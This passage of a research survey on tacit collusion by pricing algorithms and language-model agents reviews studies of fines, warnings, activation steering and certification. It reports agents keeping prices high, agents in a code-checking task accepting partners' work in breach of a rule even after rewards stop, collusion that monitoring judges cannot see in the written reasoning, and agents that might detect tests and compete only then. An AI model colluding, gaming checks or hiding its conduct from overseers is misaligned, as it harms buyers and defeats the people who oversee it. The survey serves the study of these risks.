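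Revenue in this market is highest at a price of about 1.73. A platform on commission would therefore prefer a lower price than a full cartel would charge, but it would be satisfied with the prices that the Q-learning sellers reached by themselves. The supplement shows that this depends on the sellers' costs. If costs are high enough, collusive prices are so far above the revenue-maximising level that the platform gains from bringing them down to cost. The platform loses by doing so when costs are close to zero, as with many digital products.

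Lower prices could also attract more shoppers to the platform. Johnson and colleagues calculated how many more it would need to keep its revenue or number of sales constant when the dynamic rule covered 70 percent of buyers. In the standard market, each 1 percent gain in consumer surplus would have to bring in 2 percent more shoppers to maintain revenue, but only 0.27 percent more to maintain sales. With more similar products, the figure for revenue would fall to 0.29 percent.

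Platforms also influence prices by recommending them to sellers. Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that used private information about demand to recommend prices, and found that the recommendations reduced consumer surplus by 31 percent when sellers used pricing algorithms.

A platform can also sell its top positions instead of giving them to the cheapest sellers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) examines the case where the buyer is an AI shopping agent, a program that compares offers and chooses one for a customer. These agents tend to favour certain positions on the page. In a benchmark Affonso cites, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of the listings 77 percent of the time.

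Affonso simulated a platform, six sellers of different quality and a shopping agent with biases of this kind. The platform chose how much weight its ranking gave to quality and to payments from sellers, which products received badges, and whether to place an unattractive "decoy" beside a product to make it look better. Sellers chose how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to word their descriptions. The platform and the sellers learned separately by Q-learning, without communicating.

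When only the sellers learned, consumer surplus rose by 9.6 percent compared with a market that ranked by quality and had no manipulation. Better sellers earned higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so the persuasive wording tended to steer the agent towards better products. When only the platform learned, it began to rank mainly by payment, and consumer surplus fell by 27 percent. When both learned, surplus fell by 37 percent, about twice the 17 percent fall that the separate effects add up to. Once payment counted in the ranking, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

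Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. It differs from collusion among rivals because the platform and the sellers do not compete with each other, and each gains from exploiting the agent whatever the other does. Neither has to threaten the other, so the patience condition does not apply. The dynamic display rule would help only if the platform chose to adopt it.

The ranking largely determined whether the sellers' tactics did harm. When the weight on payments was fixed at values from 0 to 0.67, the sellers' learning benefited buyers by 7 to 9 percent. At a weight of 1, where quality did not affect the ranking, their learning reduced consumer surplus by 69 percent. Affonso describes this as a switch, but reported no weights between 0.67 and 1, where the effect might change gradually.

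The shopping agent in the simulation is a formula with fixed biases rather than a language model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how real models shop and found strong position biases, but also large differences between models and changes when a provider upgraded its model. A platform would find a mixture of agents harder to predict, so the simulation may overstate the harm.

If shopping agents have position bias and mostly buy from the top of a list, a platform could also send most customers to the cheapest seller by ranking sellers by price. It would not have to hide any of the others, so most of the variety would remain. The platform would have to give up whatever sellers now pay for the top positions.

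## Fines, warnings and new entrants

A platform can discipline only the sellers on its own site, but a government can warn or fine firms in any market and make it easier for new competitors to enter. Because tacit collusion is mostly legal, fining a firm for high prices alone would be new in most countries. Researchers have begun to test such fines on language models.

### A written ban and a schedule of fines

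Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had language models run two firms that each make the same two products. The firms choose quantities rather than prices, which economists call Cournot competition. The price of each product falls as the total quantity $Q$ rises:

$$P = 100-\frac{Q}{2}.$$

Firm 1 can make product A for \$40 a unit and product B for \$50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns \$1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price of each product then rises from \$63 to \$70, and each firm earns \$1,800.

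The researchers compared three regimes. The first had no governance. The second added a notice to each agent's prompt that prohibited coordinating quantities, specialising in particular products and restricting output, and warned that a regulator might be monitoring its decisions. The third enforced a published set of rules, which the researchers call a governance graph because it lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them.

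Under these rules, an ordinary program checks the firms' quantities every round for four signs of collusion:

- both firms change their quantities sharply in the same direction
- their quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

If the signs persist, the firm gets a warning, then fines, and as a last resort a suspension, for example for five rounds. The fines are 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of \$200. Two rounds of improvement earn a credit that reduces the fine. Before each decision, each firm sees its own standing and its rival's.

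Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that such a system deters collusion if the chance of a sanction times its cost is at least the extra profit from colluding. Here colluding adds \$356 in profit per round, and the lowest fine on a profit of \$1,800 is \$630. The chance of a fine therefore has to be at least 56 percent at the lowest rate and 20 percent at the highest.

The study used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of the same model and three pairs of different models, with 90 runs per regime. It scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their competitive levels. A run received the top score, severe collusion, if either firm put more than about 84 percent of its output into one product, compared with a competitive share of 64 percent.

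| Outcome | No governance | Written ban | Published rules with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Main product's share of output, more specialised firm (approximate) | 82% | 81% | 67% |
| Both firms' total profit per run | \$79,829 | \$76,711 | \$66,815 |

The rules with fines lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. The program imposed nearly five fines per run on average, so the effect of the fines did not come from the threat alone.

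It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the notices to firms under the published rules also included advice to diversify across products and a count of their rounds of good behaviour. The written ban prohibited specialising but gave firms no feedback on whether they were complying.

It is also unclear whether buyers gained, because the score measures specialisation rather than prices. The experiment reproduces a market from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That division would count as severe collusion, but it puts 85 units of each product on the market, so the price is \$57.50, below the competitive price.

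The profits leave the same doubt. Two competing firms would together earn \$2,889 per round, and the runs lasted at least 25 rounds, so the firms without governance earned at most 11 percent more than competing firms would have. Some specialisation is also efficient in this market, because each firm makes one of the products for \$10 less than its rival does. The rules clearly discouraged the firms from dividing the market, but a regulator would want to see prices before adopting the rules.

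### A warning, a charge and a random competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly in the two-seller logit market. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 with one of the two versions of the instructions that Fish and colleagues wrote. One version cautions against unprofitable actions, and the other mentions that undercutting sells more. Garra ran each combination of instructions and remedy seven times, with 300 periods per run, and averaged prices over the last 50 periods.

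| Remedy | Competitive price | Average price, cautious instructions | Average price, undercutting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.473 | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.473 | 1.582 | 1.453 |
| Charge for expected damages | 1.473 | 1.508 | 1.432 |
| Randomly pricing entrant | 1.389 | 1.325 | 1.290 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. For agents with the cautious instructions, it cut the excess over the competitive price by more than half, but six of the seven runs still ended above that price, compared with three under the charge. Agents with the undercutting instructions were already pricing below the competitive level, and neither the warning nor the charge lowered their prices further.

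The charge imitates a lawsuit in which the firm must pay for the harm it has caused if the authorities catch it. The simulated regulator keeps a running total $X$ of each seller's overcharges, in which older overcharges gradually fade:

$$X_t = 0.9\,X_{t-1}+0.15\,(p_t-1.473)\,q_t.$$

A price below 1.473 adds nothing to $X_t$, the fine a seller would face if caught. Each period, the seller loses $\phi_t X_t$, where $\phi_t$ is the chance that the regulator detects the overcharging. This chance is 2 percent while prices stay near the competitive level. It rises once the average price over the last 25 periods is more than a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and reaches 66 percent if both sellers keep charging the monopoly price. A recent price increase raises it further. Deducting the expected loss every period, instead of drawing occasional large fines at random,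 makes the results less noisy.

At the monopoly price, the charge of about 16.3 cuts each seller's profit from 33.75 to 17.4, less than the 22.29 from competing. At lower collusive prices, however, the charge is too small to make collusion unprofitable. If both sellers charge about 1.65, each pays only 2.2 and keeps 26.9. Two agents that understood the formula could have colluded at that price, but the agents in the experiment ended at 1.51.

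The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the charge itself. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and found no clear sign that they had worked out that they were being charged. A fine can therefore influence agents that don't know it exists, at least when it comes after every period's price. Real fines arrive years later, so someone would have to include the expected cost in the agent's daily profit figures.

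The formula also requires the regulator to know the competitive price. In the simulation, Garra calculated it from the sellers' costs and the demand formula. A regulator that put it at 1.60 instead of 1.473 would find no overcharge at a price of 1.51 or even 1.59. Costs and demand are hard to estimate this precisely in an ordinary market, and the firms have reasons to exaggerate their costs.

The entrant is a third seller that picks a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. Adding any third product makes the market more competitive, so the competitive price for the two agents falls to 1.389. But the agents' prices fell much further, ending below 1.389 in every run. The entrant charged more than the agents, so it did not force their prices down by undercutting them.

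One possible reason is that the entrant does not react to anyone, so it cannot join in a tacit understanding. The agents also reacted less to each other when the entrant was present. With the cautious instructions and no remedy, an agent followed a 0.10 change in the other's price with a change of about 0.017 in its own next price. With the entrant, this response was close to zero. The agents also wrote less about price wars with the entrant present. Garra counts 1,610 sentences mentioning them without a remedy, 503 with the warning, 670 with the charge and 160 with the entrant. The first figure appears to come from three times as many runs as the others. If so, the rates per run are roughly 38, 36, 48 and 11, and only the entrant reduced such talk substantially.

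Seven runs is a small sample, and Garra tested statistically only whether the two sets of instructions led to different prices, not whether one remedy worked better than another. The entrant's large effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the warning and the charge might be. A government also can't simply order a firm to enter the market. At the prices in the experiment, the entrant would earn about 10 per period before fixed costs, less than half of what a seller earns in the competitive two-seller market, so a private firm might not find entry worthwhile.

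### A fine set by another language model

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues also added fines to the logit market, but with far less success. The sellers and a "warden" all ran on a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The warden saw both sellers' prices and profits and set a fine for each seller. Over 20 runs, the average profit gain was 0.442 without the warden and 0.393 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64.

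In a market with three sellers, the average profit gain rose from 0.154 to 0.308 when the researchers added the warden. They also repeated both tests with instructions that hinted at collusion and with instructions that demanded it. The profit gain fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three, as one would expect if the warden had no effect.

Riemer and colleagues note that the fines in the Cournot experiment worked better, and the type of market may be part of the reason. When firms collude by dividing products between them, a program can detect this from the quantities, and a notice can specify how each firm should correct it. When firms collude on price, the regulator has to judge whether a price is too high. But the type of market cannot be the whole explanation, because Garra's charge brought prices close to the competitive level in the same logit market.

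The size of the fines does not explain the difference between those two experiments either. The warden took an average of 4.2 percent of the sellers' profit, and Garra's charge took 4.7 percent in the final periods from the agents with the cautious instructions. How the fine changed with the price probably matters more. Garra's formula takes almost nothing at the competitive price and nearly half of the profit at the monopoly price, so raising the price reduces an agent's reward. A fine that takes 4 percent of profit at every price gives an agent no reason to choose one price over another.

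The warden was also poorly equipped to set the right kind of fine. Its instructions omitted the competitive price and required it to "fine the firms as little as possible" and avoid affecting their profitability. Such instructions nearly guarantee a weak deterrent, though a cautious regulator might receive similar ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving fines to a small language model's judgement than against fines in general.

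The sellers also differed. DeepSeek-V3.1 is much larger than the other model, and a small model may respond erratically to any change in its profits. Nobody appears to have applied Garra's formula to the small model or used a stronger model as the warden, so the effect of the fine is hard to separate from the effect of the seller.

Other evidence suggests that the effects of supervision and instructions depend heavily on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of supervision in a two-seller pricing market: recording the agent's decisions, asking it to revise a decision once, and vetoing the decision. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while the request for a revision moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past that price. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under all three. Riemer and colleagues found that telling agents to avoid collusion worked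 on GPT-5.4 but led the small DeepSeek model to charge more. A regulator that relied on warnings would have to test them on every model in the market, and again after each upgrade.

### Collusion that has already formed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had their rules in place from the first round, and Garra's charge began after 25 periods, so these experiments tested whether fines prevent collusion. Regulators more often have to end collusion that is well established.

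In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether language models stop colluding once they no longer have a reason to. The test uses a code-checking task rather than a market. Two agents each examine a piece of computer code and record whether it contains a bug. They then exchange short messages about it, and each decides whether to accept or reject the other's work. The rule is that an agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

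The reward encourages agents to break the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. When both have done their work properly, each earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both accept.

The experiment ran pairs of agents until they had colluded twice, saved their full memories, and restarted them from that point under different conditions. Every condition starts from the same 15 histories per model, so differences between conditions do not come from how the collusion began. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

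| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

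Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to keep it going. The agents had noticed that the reward had stopped. One DeepSeek agent wrote in its private reasoning that the reward was "no longer paid" and that it should still follow the protocol, and then accepted anyway.

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect on any model, but it was weak. It applied to each improper acceptance, so when both agents had worked correctly, mutual acceptance still earned each 10 points, compared with nothing for mutual rejection. An agent that considered only its own verdict would have gained nothing by switching to rejection, since it would have lost the 10 points for a correct verdict. The penalty also lasted only four episodes, which gave the agents little time to learn from it. By comparison, the lowest fine in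 the Cournot experiment exceeded the entire gain from dividing the market.

With GPT-6-Luna, collusion fell to 19 percent when an audit message told the agent that it had broken the rule and why, compared with 66 percent under the same penalty without the message. This adds to the suspicion that the notices in the Cournot experiment caused part of the effect seen there. The other two models responded much less to the message.

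When the reward had stopped, replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended joint acceptance, because the new agent always followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted improperly in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts, in the order of the table. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, all of the DeepSeek runs and 13 of the 15 Gemini runs.

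Deleting only part of the agents' memory usually failed to end collusion. Cahyono separately removed their past messages, their private reflections and the reasons they had given for their verdicts. Across the three models, this ended collusion in only one of nine cases, the removal of GPT-6-Luna's past messages.

Making the rule possible to follow was the most reliable remedy that left the agents' memories intact. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted errors in one agent's work, the other agent read the full log and rejected the work in nearly every case. It accepted faulty work in none of the 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of the 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of the 45 with Gemini.

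### From checking code to setting prices

These results apply only partly to markets. A seller that keeps a collusive price gives up the extra profit from undercutting, but an agent in the verification task gains nothing by rejecting good work while its partner accepts it. After the reward stops, the agents can also continue their habit without losing points, whereas a pricing agent that ignored a new fine would earn less in every period.

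The problem in the task began with a rule that nobody could follow, and Cahyono accepts that relying on summaries was at first a reasonable response. Price collusion has no obvious counterpart to this cause, since sellers can always charge less. The closest equivalent might be a market rule that makes undercutting profitable, such as the dynamic display rule, but the experiment tests nothing like it.

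Even among verification tasks, the results varied. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, agents answered questions from a database instead of checking code. Collusion again continued when the reward stopped without notice, in 12 of 25 episodes, but agents who knew that the reward had stopped colluded in only 1 of 25.

Cahyono also ran two small market experiments with GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable test of persistence. In the logit market, three of five pairs of sellers settled into a collusive price range. New agents did not necessarily price competitively. When both sellers were replaced, prices rose above the collusive range because the new agents started near the highest price in their instructions.

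The other experiment used the double auction from Agrawal and colleagues. Sellers whose memory Cahyono had wiped read the public record of past trades and went on charging the same price. Most of these sessions had not reached a collusive price before the wipe, so they show little about collusion. They do suggest that wiping memory is a limited remedy when prices are public, because agents can recover much of the lost information from the trading record.

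A limited memory could still help. In a test on five of the GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only the last five episodes after the reward had stopped. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and ended by the fourth episode. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested saw the last hundred periods. If such an agent changed its price every ten minutes, the record of its old profits would disappear in about 17 hours, but its notes to itself could preserve the lesson for much longer.

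## Steering the activations of pricing agents

Fines and memory wipes are two ways to try to stop agents from colluding. A firm can also change how its agent arrives at a price, most simply by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. Riemer and colleagues compared several such sentences with steering the model's activations directly.

### Telling an agent not to collude

Their sellers competed in the two-seller logit market and ran on the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The agents kept no notes between periods. Their price history began with one round of prices within 0.05 of the competitive price, so that any collusion had to develop during the run. The researchers repeated the main comparisons on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

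| Instructions | DeepSeek 7B: price | DeepSeek 7B: profit gain | GPT-5.4: price | GPT-5.4: profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise long-run profit | 1.669 | 0.442 | 1.554 | 0.202 |
| The same, and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 | 1.474 | 0.000 |
| Avoid collusion, with Wikipedia's account of cartels | 2.068 | 0.013 | 1.474 | 0.001 |
| Avoid collusion, with a warning about penalties | 1.957 | 0.211 | 1.474 | 0.000 |

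When the researchers told the small model to avoid collusion, its average price rose almost to the monopoly level of 1.925, yet each seller's profit fell from 27.4 to 24.4. The fall in profit is within the margin of error, but the rise in price is not. Two sellers charging a steady 1.90 would have earned 33.7 each, so the agents' prices must have varied widely around that average.

Riemer and colleagues suspect that the extra text made the small model reason worse. The GPT-5.4 results support this, since the same sentence brought that model almost exactly to the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues found an even stronger effect on GPT-5-mini, where an instruction to avoid collusion cut the price charged by two patient agents from 2.31 to 1.04. At that price each seller earns about 2 per period instead of the competitive 22.29, so a firm would have good reason to delete the instruction.

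Telling the small model that the government was monitoring its behaviour lowered the profit gain to 0.278, while telling it that the government was monitoring its thoughts left the gain at 0.439. When the prompt dropped the business vocabulary and presented the task as choosing a number X to maximise Y, the agents charged 2.83, close to the stated maximum of 2.89, and earned far less than under competition.

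Some of the small model's high prices may have come from mistakes rather than collusion. In a version of the market with no competitor, it charged 2.14 on average and earned only 72 percent of the available profit. It earned 88 percent when told to maximise demand instead of profit.

### How the steering vector is built

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through layers, 28 in this model, and at every layer the model represents it as a list of 3,584 numbers, called activations. Riemer and colleagues looked for a direction in these activations that separates reasoning that leads to collusion from reasoning that leads to competition.

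They started with ten ordinary runs under the instruction to maximise profit. For each of the 300 periods in each run, they restored the market to that point and simulated ten continuations of ten periods each, about 300,000 simulated periods in total. They used the average profit gain over the continuations to measure where the market was heading. They ignored the first two rounds of each run, which had an outsized effect on later profits.

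They then picked the 50 periods that pointed most strongly towards collusion and the 50 that pointed most strongly towards competition. For each one, they fed the model its own prompt and reasoning again, recorded the activations at every token of the reasoning, and averaged them into one list of numbers. The steering vector is the average difference between the two groups:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{high}}-h_i^{\text{low}}\right).$$

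Here $h_i^{\text{high}}$ is the averaged list for a collusive example and $h_i^{\text{low}}$ is the one for a competitive example. If each list had only two numbers, and the lists averaged (3, 1) for collusive examples and (1, 1) for competitive ones, the vector would be (2, 0), and steering would change only the first number.

The researchers rescaled the vector to a length of 1. While the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, they added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength $m$, to the activations of each new token at one layer:

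$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + m\,v.$$

A negative steering strength pushes the agents towards competition and a positive one towards collusion. The labels came from the profits that followed, so the method didn't need a definition of collusion in words.

The paper's main text describes selecting examples by the largest changes in expected profit gain, while its appendix describes selecting the periods where that gain was highest and lowest. The difference could matter because both sellers may already have been charging high prices in a period with a high expected profit gain. A vector built from such periods might partly represent high prices in the record rather than a decision to raise them.

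### What steering did to prices

Steering worked best at layer 18, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The correlation between steering strength and profit gain was 0.97 there, 0.81 at layer 12 and close to zero at layer 26. The table shows the layer 18 results, along with two measures, produced by other models, of how collusive the agents' written reasoning looked.

| Strength | Price | Profit gain | Chance of "yes, colluding" from the 7B model | Collusion score from Llama-3.3-70B (1 to 10) |
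|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 | 0.013 | 32.4% | 7.6 |
| −35 | 1.506 | 0.045 | 33.6% | 6.9 |
| 0 | 1.669 | 0.442 | 34.3% | 6.2 |
| +35 | 1.738 | 0.625 | 32.4% | 4.4 |
| +50 | 1.766 | 0.781 | 33.7% | 3.2 |

At a strength of −50, the agents charged 0.02 more than the competitive price, and their prices varied much less between runs than before. At +50, they colluded more profitably than agents explicitly told to collude, whose profit gain was 0.611.

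Agents steered at −50 had a profit gain of 0.013, the same as agents that had read Wikipedia's account of cartels, but the second group charged 2.07. A regulator who looked only at profits could not have told the two groups apart.

Every run began near the competitive price, so a vector that made the agents more likely to repeat earlier prices would also have kept them close to 1.47. Starting steered agents at 1.90 would test for this effect and show whether steering can end established collusion, which was hard to do in Cahyono's experiments on code checking.

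Steering away from a trait is often harder than steering towards it. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B, using answers the model gave when told to show the trait or its opposite. When the model divided \$100 with a stranger in a game, steering towards altruism raised its average gift from \$15 to \$55. Steering away from altruism had a weak effect and, at higher strengths, made the model more generous again. The pricing agents may have responded differently because both ends of the collusion vector came from decisions the model had actually made in the market.

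Sun and Zhang also found that strong steering made the model's answers less coherent. Its stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The pricing agents' steady prices suggest that they avoided the worst of these problems, but keeping a price steady in an unchanging market requires little skill. A harder test would be to raise a steered agent's costs and see whether it responds sensibly.

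Sun and Zhang also built separate vectors for the model's predictions of other players' behaviour. These changed the predictions more than the vectors for the model's own behaviour did. Such a vector might make a pricing agent less likely to predict a price war, but they did not test this in a pricing market.

### What the judges saw in the reasoning

When asked whether the reasoning showed collusion, the 7-billion-parameter model gave almost the same answer at every steering strength. Riemer and colleagues used a panel of seven models, including two from OpenAI and one from Meta, to check that this was not a weakness of one judge. The correlation between steering strength and the chance of a "yes" was 0.025 across the panel. When the judges gave scores from 1 to 10 instead, the correlation was −0.277, which was in the wrong direction and just short of statistical significance.

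The results for individual judges cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that steering changes behaviour without changing the meaning of the reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B's average score fell from 7.6 for the most competitive agents to 3.2 for the most collusive ones, a far larger difference than chance would produce. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved the same way, from 4.7 to 2.7. The text must therefore have changed in some way that affected these judges' scores, but in the wrong direction. Perhaps competitive agents write more about their rival's price, and the judges scored this as a sign of coordination. A regulator who relied on Llama would have investigated the competitive sellers and cleared the colluding ones, but a classifier trained on labelled examples might use the same differences correctly.

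The 7-billion-parameter judge could detect collusion when the agents were ordered to collude. Its average score rose from 3.4 to 6.4 when their instructions included such an order. It was much worse at detecting collusion that nobody had ordered, even in unsteered agents. In one test, the instructions recommended cooperating with the competitor. Adding a sentence that told the agents the government was monitoring their thoughts raised the profit gain from 0.32 to 0.62, but the judge's estimated chance of collusion stayed at about 36 percent. Lee and Park reached a similar conclusion by comparing the competitive stance in unsteered agents' reasoning with the stance implied by their prices.

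### Other markets and other models

The steering vector from the two-seller market also worked with three sellers when the researchers steered all of them. When they changed the scale of prices so that a unit cost 3.2 or 10 instead of 1, steering strength remained closely correlated with profit gain, at 0.97 and 0.86 respectively. Its correlation with price was 0.89 when a unit cost 3.2, but fell to 0.46 and was no longer statistically significant when a unit cost 10.

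These tests may have changed more than the price scale. Under the paper's demand formula, multiplying all prices by 10 should raise the competitive price to 14.73, but the paper reports 10.49. If only this benchmark is wrong, the correlations still hold. However, Riemer and colleagues report only correlations for these markets, so the tests do not show whether steering brought prices down to the competitive level.

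Activations in one model do not correspond to those in another, so each new model needs its own vector. For five models from the Qwen-3 series, the researchers built vectors from the same set of reasoning examples that they had collected from the DeepSeek model. These are the results at a strength of −50:

| Model | Price | Profit gain | Correlation of strength with profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
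| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.575 | 0.010 | 0.69 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.480 | −0.007 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.508 | 0.062 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.569 | −0.001 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.486 | 0.025 | 0.95 |

The method became unreliable only with the smallest model, which was bad at setting prices even without steering. Qwen3-14B's price stayed 0.10 above the competitive level, higher than GPT-5.4 charged with no instruction against collusion, so Riemer and colleagues overstate the result for that model when they call the transfer to the larger models almost flawless. The DeepSeek model's developers made it by training an earlier Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's output, so a model from an unrelated family would be a harder test.

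### Whether anyone is enforcing the high price

Even if steering brought the price to exactly 1.473, it would be unclear what steering had changed. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) looks for punishment, as Calvano and colleagues did, instead of relying on prices and profits. The test copies a running market exactly, forces one agent in the copy to cut its price by, for example, 10 percent, and compares the rival's next price in the two versions.

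Q-learning programs again punished a rival's price cuts. Of nine prompted language models, only GPT-5.2 did so. It matched the full cut, whereas a seller that cared only about current profit would have matched about 37 percent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the other models seemed to price by rules that had little to do with the market, since changing the currency unit changed how competitive their prices looked.

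Tran and Yu also cast doubt on the evidence that language models punish one another in ordinary play. Fish and colleagues found that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern when its goal covered only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish anyone.

If many language models overprice out of habit, changing the agent makes more sense than weakening the punishment for undercutting. Nobody appears to have run this test on steered agents. It would show whether the steering vector removes the agent's threat to punish undercutting or only lowers the price it habitually charges.

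### Training instead of steering

A developer can also change an agent permanently by training it further. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on 400 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. They trained one version on the choices of a purely self-interested player and a "moral" version on those of a player that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They then put pairs of identical agents in the logit market and gave them the two sets of instructions from Fish and colleagues.

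| Agents | Average price, cautious instructions | Average price, undercutting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the extra training | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested version | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral version | 1.639 | 1.436 |

Both kinds of training lowered prices, although neither used pricing data. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three runs per cell. The moral version's low prices are also hard to explain by the preference it was supposed to learn, because two sellers who charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price, and this version cooperated with the other player in most Prisoner's Dilemmas. Lu and colleagues regard its low prices as consistent with its moral preference, but that holds only if the agent also considers the buyers, who have no counterpart in the training game. It is difficult to predict when the training would fail until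 someone explains why it worked.

Training on pricing itself can teach an agent to price competitively or to keep prices high, depending on the rival it trains against. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that at first charged far more than a monopolist would. It learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive price, when trained against a copy of itself, but it learned to keep prices high when trained against a rival that copied its last price. Two copies of the second agent each charged 2.00 and earned one and a half times the competitive profit.

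Agents trained against a rival that kept undercutting the monopoly price also charged 2.00, but they had learned to match price cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the agent enforced the high price against a 10 percent cut. A firm that trained its agent only to deal with a rival's undercutting could therefore end up with one that helps sustain a cartel when it meets a copy of itself.

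When the training credited each price only with the profit from that period, the agents moved towards the competitive price against all of these rivals. This is like setting the weight that a Q-learning program puts on future profit to zero. But the agents trained this way against a copy of themselves or the undercutting rival had learned a fixed markup. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, these agents still added about 0.50 to cost and charged roughly 10.50, far below the competitive price of 14.73. An agent can therefore look competitive in one test market because its fixed markup happens to be close to the competitive markup there.

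### Who could steer, and who would want to

Steering requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes. Anyone can steer a model with public weights, but only OpenAI could steer GPT-5.4. Further training is possible without the weights if the developer offers it as a service. Instructions need no special access, and they worked well on GPT-5.4. Keppo and colleagues warn that firms may have no incentive to add such instructions and that regulators may be unable to verify them.

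The incentive problem is at least as serious for steering. With the default instructions, each seller in the DeepSeek experiment earned 27.4 per period. The profit gain implies earnings of about 22.4 at a steering strength of −50, a loss of 18 percent, and about 31.2 at +50. A firm that runs its own model could switch between these settings by changing the sign of the steering strength, and the judges' results suggest that the agent's written reasoning would not reveal the change.

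### Certification before deployment

Competition law mostly looks for evidence of an agreement or an intention to collude. In experiments by Riemer and colleagues, prices could still be high when a firm's instructions forbade collusion, and the agent's reasoning gave judges no reliable sign of collusion. They therefore propose that reasoning agents should need a certificate before they make market decisions. The law would presume that a firm using such an agent intends to collude unless the firm can show that the agent competes, based on its behaviour in representative markets.

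They leave the full design to others but set out several requirements:

- The tests should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
- Examiners should measure prices and profits, not stated reasons, and should require rational pricing near the competitive level as well as the absence of excess profit.
- The agent should face copies of itself and a range of other sellers, including known colluders and known competitors.
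- The certificate should cover one fixed prompt template, and any further training, added instructions or steering should void it.

The agents that charged 2.07 after reading about cartels would fail the pricing requirement. Tran and Yu's result suggests adding tests with different currencies and demand, since an agent with a fixed markup could pass in a single market. A fixed template would also help with GPT-5.4, because the certification would then cover the instruction that made it compete.

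A certificate could cover one product and region, or a model in all its uses. Riemer and colleagues see the transfer results as a sign that a broad certificate is possible. They also recognise that an intervention this easy to apply is easy to undo. They want certified controls to be difficult for a firm to reverse secretly, but do not offer a way to achieve this. Steering does not meet that condition when it runs on a firm's own computers, but it might if the model's developer applied it and the firm could not access the setting.

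An agent might also detect that it is being tested and compete only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions only under test conditions. Its written reasoning may not reveal this either, so the researchers suggest checking its activations for signs that it has detected the test, and steering the activations to suppress them.

### Objections to the proposal

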